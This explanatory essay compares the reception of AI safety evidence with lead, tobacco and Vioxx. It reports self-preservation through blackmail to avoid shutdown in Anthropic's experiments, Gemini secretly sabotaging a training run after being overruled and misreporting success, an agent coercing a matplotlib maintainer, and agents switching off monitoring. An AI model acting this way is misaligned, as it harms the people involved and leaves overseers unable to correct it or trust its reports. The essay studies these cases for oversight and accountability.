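In September 2026 Amodei called for a slowdown in AI development, and Altman, Musk and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind supported him. In November he proposed a law that would require risk assessments and outside testing, and let the government block dangerous training. David Sacks called the plan "regulatory capture", according to a December article in Axios, *AI leaders beg*. The phrase means that companies shape regulation to suit themselves, for example by supporting rules that small competitors can't afford to follow. Sacks had made the same accusation in October 2025, when he wrote that Anthropic was running a "sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering."

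Sacks's accusation doesn't fit the pattern of a company attacking a scientist. He is an adviser to President Trump and a technology investor, he was not speaking for an AI company that Amodei had criticised, and his targets were some of the most powerful people in the industry. He did, however, respond to a warning by questioning the motives behind it.

The worry is reasonable, because large companies have often welcomed rules that burden their smaller rivals. A reader could test it by checking which companies the law would cover, what a risk assessment would cost a small developer and whether Anthropic would have to delay its own models. If the law applied only to the few companies that build the most powerful systems, it would be a poor way to keep startups out.

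### Is there an AI version of the Merck list?

By early December 2026, nobody had published an AI company's list of critics to "neutralise" or "discredit", a dossier like the one on Wigand, or profiles like those kept by v-Fluence. The table sorts the known cases by the kind of response each critic received. A dash means there is no clear example.

| Critic | Personal conduct or character | Motives or funding | Legal or contractual pressure | Answer to the evidence | Effect on job or position |
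|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gebru, 2020 | — | — | — | Missing research on efficiency | Left Google, which calls it a resignation |
| Toner, 2023 | — | — | — | — | Altman tried to have her replaced |
| Departing OpenAI staff, to 2024 | — | — | Equity at risk if they refused to stay silent | — | — |
| Aschenbrenner, 2024 | Accused of sharing information | — | — | — | Fired, reason disputed |
| Nonprofit groups, 2025 | — | Asked about money from Musk | Subpoenas | — | — |
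| Bores, 2025–26 | Advertisements about an old job | — | — | Argument against state laws | Campaign to defeat him |
| Coxon, 2026 | — | — | — | Senior staff agreed | Resigned |
| Korbak, Wang and Balesni, 2026 | "Breach of trust" | — | — | — | Fired, reason disputed |
| Robinson, 2026 | — | — | — | General assurance | Resigned |
| Cathedral, 2026 | Accused of not disclosing all its testing | — | — | Details of what the agents reached | — |
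| AI company leaders, 2025–26 | — | "Regulatory capture" | — | — | — |

The most troubling cases involve OpenAI's power over its own staff and its use of subpoenas. The exit agreements are the only case where the company's own documents prove the pressure, and OpenAI withdrew them within days of the first report. The public knows about the firings only from what each side chose to say.

The lack of a known list at an AI company is weak evidence that none exists. A Merck employee sent the email about 36 doctors in 1999, and outsiders learned of it in 2005 only because a widow's lawyer read it out in court. A similar email written at an AI company in 2024 could easily still be private.

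## What do the older cases suggest about the reception of AI safety evidence?

Herbert Needleman could study lead without a lead company's help. He needed children to study, their teeth and a laboratory, and anyone trying to prove him wrong needed the same things. But an outsider who wants to know whether an AI company lost control of a model during an internal test needs the company's logs or an employee willing to describe them.

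California's 2026 lawsuit against OpenAI suggests how much outsiders may be missing. According to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026), the state alleges that OpenAI told investigators about more than 80 incidents in which it lost control of agents during testing, but publicly disclosed only 27. The state hasn't proved this, and the two counts may use different definitions of an incident. Still, outsiders couldn't have worked out either number on their own.

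Personal attacks do the most damage to claims that nobody else can check. Other scientists could repeat Needleman's work, but nobody else can check a former employee's account of an unpublished log without seeing the log.

Vioxx is the closest of the older cases to AI. Merck ran the main trials, and Singh could only keep asking for the numbers. But Merck had to give its results to the FDA, whose reviewers could disagree with the company. David Graham could also study the records of patients in California. As of early December 2026, companies did not need approval from any American agency to release an AI model.

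| | Lead and smoking | Vioxx | AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who could gather the main evidence | Anyone with subjects and a laboratory | Merck, or researchers with patient records | Anyone for released models, the developer for the rest |
| What the company held | Internal memos and research | Full trial data | Logs, training records, unreleased models |
| Time needed to repeat a study | Often years | Often years | Sometimes days |
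| Source of the worrying results | Mostly outside scientists | Mostly Merck's own trials | Often the developers |
| Changes to the product | Few | None | New models every few months |

The last three rows partly make up for the first two. A sceptic with a few hundred dollars can test a released model over a weekend, and AI companies have published many of the worst results themselves, which makes those results hard for them to discredit.

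### The blackmail experiments

Anthropic's 2025 blackmail experiments are a good example of research whose findings outsiders could test. The researchers gave a model access to a fictional company's email, which revealed that an executive was having an affair and planned to shut the model down that afternoon. Nobody told the model to blackmail him. Transformer's *Are AI scheming evaluations broken?* reports that in one run Claude Opus 4 wrote, "Cancel the 5pm wipe, and this information remains confidential."

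In June 2025 Anthropic published results from tests of 16 models from several companies. Some models helped with corporate espionage when they could not reach their goals any other way, according to Fortune (2025). VentureBeat reported that leading models resorted to blackmail 65 to 96 per cent of the time when they faced both replacement and a conflict over goals. When the researchers removed both pressures, the models behaved harmlessly, with one exception.

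The lead author, Aengus Lynch, told Transformer that the team closed off one option after another until the harmful one looked best. For example, if a model planned to email the chief executive instead, the researchers added a line saying the chief executive was on a plane. In a post quoted in *Was Anthropics case study where agents used blackmail to avoid shutdown debunked?*, Lynch said he had gone through "hundreds of prompts" to trigger blackmail in Claude, and was shocked when the same prompts worked on every other leading model.

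The researchers had searched for a scenario that produced blackmail, so a rate of 96 per cent is very weak evidence of how often a model would blackmail someone in a real office. The results for other companies' models are a little more informative. Lynch had tuned the prompts on Claude, but they also produced blackmail in those models, which suggests that the weakness was not limited to one company's training.

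### The lesson from the chimpanzees

The most serious criticism of this kind of test came from people at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI systems, who want more research on the subject. *Lessons from a Chimp* (Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues, 2025) compared studies of AI "scheming", the covert pursuit of goals that people don't want, with attempts in the 1960s and 1970s to teach apes sign language. The apes' trainers reported the most impressive signs and didn't work out how many would have occurred by chance. When the psychologist Herb Terrace reviewed recordings of his chimpanzee, Nim, he found that the trainers had been unknowingly prompting the right signs.

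Summerfield and colleagues think AI researchers risk making the same mistakes. They object that many studies rely on anecdotes, lack control conditions, don't define what would count as scheming, and describe results as if models had intentions. In one famous story, GPT-4 hired a worker through TaskRabbit and lied to him, but a researcher had suggested the website and did the browsing.

They object that the blackmail study's scenario blocked other ways of meeting the goal and put strong pressure on the model. A model in such a story may just be following its instructions and the plot. They suggest testing the same conflict with a harmless subject, for instance by telling a model to recommend one dessert and also that another is better. If models waver between desserts as often as they waver about shutting down, the shutdown result probably comes from conflicting instructions and has little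 to do with a wish to survive.

Summerfield and colleagues also write that most of these papers come from a small, close-knit group who expect very powerful AI soon and may read too much into their results. Although this remark is about the researchers themselves, Summerfield and colleagues use it to argue for more safeguards against bias, and they credit the researchers with genuine concern. A company that used the same remark to justify ignoring the results would be doing something quite different.

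The researchers had good answers to some of these criticisms. Evan Hubinger of Anthropic said the team had always presented the work as a stress test, not an example of normal use. Ryan Greenblatt, lead author on another study of deceptive behaviour, felt critics were grouping it with weaker work, and Summerfield and colleagues had praised its control condition. Lynch pointed out that the model could always decide that blackmail was harmful and accept being replaced.

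Much of the disagreement goes away once each side says what it is measuring. A locksmith who opens a safe on the 200th attempt has shown that it can be opened, which matters to anyone who owns one, but has not shown that burglars often succeed. Mayne, in *AI Safety Researchers Should Care About Eval Quality*, similarly distinguishes proving that a threat exists from measuring how likely it is. He accepts that "scary demos" may bring money into the field, but warns that the field would lose the trust of funders and the public if it exaggerated repeatedly.

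### Repeating the test

One outside critic who found Anthropic's scenario bizarre spent a few days in 2025 rewriting it to resemble an ordinary office. In 30 runs, Claude Opus 4 blackmailed the executive only once, but in about half it tried to resist being replaced, for example by leaking the affair to colleagues or inventing technical problems. The critic found this more alarming than the original result. When the critic deleted a sentence telling the model to consider what the situation meant for its ability to pursue its goals, the model did not resist in any of ten runs of one version. But deleting the sentence from Anthropic's original scenario did not stop the blackmail.

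Ten or 30 runs is a small number, but this one exchange revealed part of the cause and a more realistic version of the problem. The critic in the AI case could change one sentence and see whether the result changed, while Needleman and Ernhart argued for a decade about whether adding age to a statistical model would change the answer.

A repeated test can be hard to interpret when the product has changed. *Narration-of-Thought* (2026), a paper on a prompting method, reran the blackmail and espionage scenarios on newer models. The models refused the espionage outright, and in the blackmail scenario they mostly refused or ran out of space while apparently refusing. This doesn't show that the 2025 results were wrong, because developers had trained later models to behave better, and a model may recognise a scenario that thousands of people have discussed online. The paper calls for harder, less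 public scenarios.

### Which responses were rebuttals?

David Sacks, the Trump adviser who accused Anthropic of regulatory capture, used several kinds of argument against the blackmail study in a 2026 television interview (Fox Business' *Expert rips ‘irresponsible’ AI study over blackmail scenarios*). He said that the researchers had revised the prompt more than 200 times, that blackmail was "really the only logical result", and that a year later nobody had seen such behaviour in real-world use. All three claims are rebuttals, because someone could check them.

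The first is consistent with what Lynch had said himself. The second goes too far, since even in this scenario the models did not blackmail every time. The third was a reasonable point about blackmail to avoid shutdown, but *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026) describes a real case of something similar. A volunteer who helped maintain the programming library matplotlib rejected code from an autonomous AI agent, which then published a personal attack on him to pressure him into changing his mind. This was attempted coercion by ad hominem attack, though not blackmail, because the agent had no secret to hold over him.

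Sacks also called the study "irresponsible" and said its creators wanted a "headline-grabbing result". This attack on their motives has some basis. A member of Anthropic's alignment team told the journalist Gideon Lewis-Kraus that the point was "to have something to describe to policymakers" (quoted in Willison, 2026). Like DiFranza's letter about "smoking guns", the remark is a good reason to ask whether the researchers published only their most dramatic results, but it doesn't change the fact that the model wrote the email to the executive.

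Sacks had earlier cited *Lessons from a Chimp* as showing that these tests have "a flawed methodology, effectively designed to grab headlines". Summerfield and colleagues did criticise the methodology, but they didn't accuse anyone of designing experiments for publicity. They wrote that they wanted better methods because they took the risks seriously. Researchers can't stop others from using honest criticism this way, but withholding it wouldn't help the field.

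His charge of regulatory capture had even less to do with the data on what the models did, since it concerned Anthropic's influence on state laws. The reply from Jack Clark, an Anthropic co-founder, was also unrelated to the models' behavior. He called the charge "perplexing" and said the company agreed with the administration in many areas, according to The Decoder's *Trump's AI advisor accuses Anthropic of "regulatory capture"*.

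### When the model is the witness

Sometimes a model reports its own misbehaviour. In one of the simulations run by Lynch and colleagues, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro was working for a fictional research team that wanted to remove certain internal features from another model during training. Gemini objected, but the project's leader overruled it. Gemini then secretly replaced the file that specified what to remove with one full of zeros, so the training removed nothing, and reported a successful run. When the leader asked directly whether the run had used the approved file, Gemini admitted the swap and later wrote, "I actively hid my actions to avoid detection."

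Companies can't threaten Gemini's career as they can a scientist's, but Gemini also has no reputation for honesty to support its admission. Anyone who dislikes the admission can say that the model made it up or was playing a part, and sometimes they will be right. Models state false things with confidence, and leading questions might get a model to confess to something it never did. Summerfield and colleagues compare a model to an actor whose convincing performance as a gangster doesn't show how the actor behaves offstage.

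In Gemini's case, the evidence includes both the admission and a transcript that records the model creating the file of zeros hours before anyone questioned it. Even without Gemini's account of its reasons, a reader can see that it changed the run and left this out of its summary.

OpenAI has tried to make models' admissions more dependable. *Split Personality Training* (2026) describes how the company trained models to write a separate confession after the main answer. It scored the confession for honesty, independently of task performance, so a model could admit to cheating without lowering its score for the answer. The models rarely failed to confess when they had misbehaved. Other researchers trained models to admit simple factual mistakes and found that the models also became more willing to admit to hidden goals.

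Even if a model rarely fails to confess a violation, many of its confessions may be false. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model breaks its instructions in 100 out of 10,000 tasks and confesses in 90 of those cases, but also confesses wrongly in 2 per cent of the other 9,900 tasks, or 198. Only 90 of its 288 confessions are true, or 31 per cent, so a confession alone does not prove a violation. Dismissing them all as role-play would still be a mistake, because checking the logs for those 288 tasks would find 90 of the 100 violations with much less work than checking all 10,000.

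The check works only if the logs are reliable. Boone (2026) reports in *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* that California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, noted in the lawsuit that OpenAI had reported finding that agents inside the company could suppress monitoring alerts and switch off monitoring. A developer should therefore keep a copy of the logs where the agent can't change them. A model's failure to mention an influence on its answer also proves little. In one experiment that Summerfield and colleagues describe, models often changed their answers because of a hint but mentioned it in their written reasoning only 20 to 30 per cent of the time.

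### How internal documents could become public

Merck's list of doctors took about six years to reach a courtroom. Investigators have moved much faster on the Hugging Face break-in, which OpenAI disclosed on 21 July 2026. *US state AGs tell OpenAI to preserve materials related to Hugging Face* (MLex, 2026) reports that by 4 August, 15 state attorneys general had told the company to preserve everything related to the break-in. Such an early letter matters because a company that deletes messages after receiving it risks serious trouble in court.

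California served an investigative subpoena on OpenAI on 30 September and sued on 16 November. The state accuses the company of misleading the public about its safety practices and of creating a public nuisance. It wants court orders to change those practices, the surrender of any profits from them, and $2,500 for each violation by each of two defendants. OpenAI's spokesman, Drew Pusateri, replied that the state was singling out one company over a problem that every major AI lab has identified, and pointed to the technical and independent reports OpenAI had published. Anthropic's models had also broken into other organisations' systems, which supports his point. If the case continues, the state can demand internal messages and question employees under oath, which would show whether those reports left out anything important.

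The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which protects American consumers, sent its own demands to OpenAI and Anthropic in October. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *FTC subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic over rogue AI safety incidents* that each demand ran to more than 50 pages and covered security incidents, safeguards and marketing. The commission also plans to make executives testify. OpenAI promised to engage constructively.

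The public may still not see the documents. Agencies usually keep what they collect confidential during an investigation, and a settlement can end a lawsuit before trial. But a settlement can also require a company to publish its files, as the tobacco settlement did, and California could ask OpenAI for something similar.

The reported demands are also about incidents and safeguards, not the treatment of critics. An email proposing to discredit a researcher would become public only if it happened to fall within one of them. Merck's list became public that way, in a lawsuit about a death.

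Private lawsuits can also make documents public. In May 2026 a coalition of more than 50 labour, philanthropic and civic groups said that Elon Musk's case against OpenAI was producing new evidence about the company's governance (Economic Security Project's *EyesOnOpenAI Coalition* (2026)). The coalition opposed OpenAI's restructuring, so it had reason to stress the most damaging evidence.

Legal demands can also hurt the people who produce safety evidence. The FTC plans to send demands to outside AI organisations later. If those organisations include small nonprofit evaluators, answering 50 pages of questions could take up months of their time, as R.J. Reynolds's subpoena took up months of Fischer's. The FTC could reduce the burden by asking evaluators only for specific test records.

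### What the law protects employees from

In September 2025, California passed SB 53, the first American law written for whistleblowers at frontier AI companies. It forbids covered companies to use a rule or contract to stop employees from disclosing information that they have reasonable cause to believe reveals a catastrophic risk or a violation of the law (Mondaq). OpenAI's old exit agreements, which barred any criticism, would be hard to enforce against such a disclosure today.

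California's new AI law covers reports to the attorney general, federal authorities or certain people inside the company, but not posts on X, magazine articles or conversations with an outside evaluator. Its special protections are also limited to staff whose job is to assess or manage serious safety risks, so an engineer on another team who comes across a worrying log may have to rely on older laws. Luskin (2025), in *California's New AI Law Misses the Mark on Whistleblower Protections*, still credits the law with giving employees a secure channel and requiring companies to post employees' rights in the workplace.

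The law covers only frontier developers, meaning companies that have used more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations to train a model, and its strictest duties apply only to those that also earn more than $500 million a year. In January 2026, LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* listed two publicly known frontier developers, xAI and OpenAI, and only OpenAI met the revenue test. The list has probably grown since, because newer models generally take more computing power to train.

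Under the law, a model deceiving its developer is a reportable safety incident if the deception increases catastrophic risk, unless it happens in a test designed to provoke it. This exclusion is sensible, because otherwise researchers would have to report every successful experiment. But it also gives companies room to dispute whether an incident was reportable. An employee might call an incident a loss of control, while the company says the test was designed to provoke that behaviour.

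A broader federal law, the AI Whistleblower Protection Act, was still a bill in July 2026. In *The AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, Gitau, Sayidali and colleagues (2026) support the bill but warn that it could leave out evaluators whom companies hire on contract. They may know as much about a model's failures as anyone on staff, and a company can drop them without firing anybody. Bloomberg Government's *AI Needs Whistleblowers to Expose Problems as Technology Grows* notes that older state laws against retaliation may help, and that employees of publicly traded companies have some federal protection when they report securities fraud. That federal protection may not cover a warning about a dangerous model, which doesn't always involve fraud on investors.

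In Europe, the code of practice for general-purpose AI includes whistleblower protections, and OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI have signed its safety chapter, according to METR. The European Commission was due to begin enforcement in August 2026.

### Letting readers check

Needleman kept his data from the industry for years, whereas Lynch and colleagues put all the transcripts from their 2026 experiments online. In the scenario with the file of zeros, they ran 12 models 20 times each. Gemini 3.1 Pro interfered with the training in 19 of its 20 runs, and in 11 of those it hid what it had done. One other model interfered secretly once, and the remaining ten never did so in a combined 200 runs.

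Two of the study's five authors work at Anthropic and a Google model did worst, so a reader might naturally suspect Anthropic of making a competitor look bad. That reader can read the 11 runs. Lynch and colleagues also warned against ranking the models by these rates, because they had developed the scenario by testing it on Gemini and one of Anthropic's models. Gemini also wrote in 12 of its 20 runs that it might be in a test, more often than any other model, which makes its behaviour harder to interpret.

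Publishing everything creates a problem that researchers studying lead exposure never faced. A published test scenario can end up in the training data of the next model, which may then behave well only in that scenario, whereas publishing one child's IQ score doesn't change the amount of lead in the next child's teeth. AI researchers could publish their old scenarios and give the new ones to an independent body that can run them without releasing them.

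Such a body also needs access to models before release. In *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, Souly, Kirk and colleagues tested whether four models, including an early version of Claude Opus 4.5, would sabotage safety research. They found no confirmed sabotage, though two of the models often refused to help with the research. Outside testers can thus clear a model as well as embarrass its maker. Apollo Research's *More capable models are better at in-context scheming* compares an early version of Claude Opus 4 with the released one and found much less scheming in the later version, but Apollo needed Anthropic's permission to make the comparison. A company that can withdraw such permission has some power over a tester, even if it never withdraws it.

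### Where the older cases are a poor guide

Lead, tobacco smoke and Vioxx had already harmed people by the time of the worst disputes, and researchers could count the victims. Some AI evidence also documents harm that has already happened, including the records of real break-ins. But much of it concerns what later systems might do, and the blackmail test involved a fictional executive. If a developer fixes a weakness before it hurts anyone, the warning may look like a false alarm, and no later clinical trial will settle the argument as APPROVe did for Vioxx.

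AI companies also replace their models faster than disputes about them can be settled. Merck sold the same drug from 1999 to 2004, so a finding from 2000 still applied when the company withdrew the drug. An AI company can truthfully respond to a year-old study by saying it has replaced the model. Anthropic has reported substantial progress on its original blackmail test, and Lynch and colleagues then found different failures in newer models from several companies. Critics therefore have to keep repeating their tests, and a company that delays their access by six months may never need to answer the original question.

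An AI company's public warning about its future models is weaker evidence than the private email in which Merck's research chief blamed Vioxx, because the warning may also be marketing.

The older cases are well known because they went so badly, and nobody has a comparable record of the companies that received a warning and quietly fixed the product. They are therefore not enough to conclude that AI companies are at an earlier stage of the path tobacco companies took. The openness of AI companies in 2025 and 2026 doesn't prove that they will act differently, because they published those results when few laws penalized them for it. California's lawsuit may be the first real test of whether they keep publishing when their own reports can be used against them in court.
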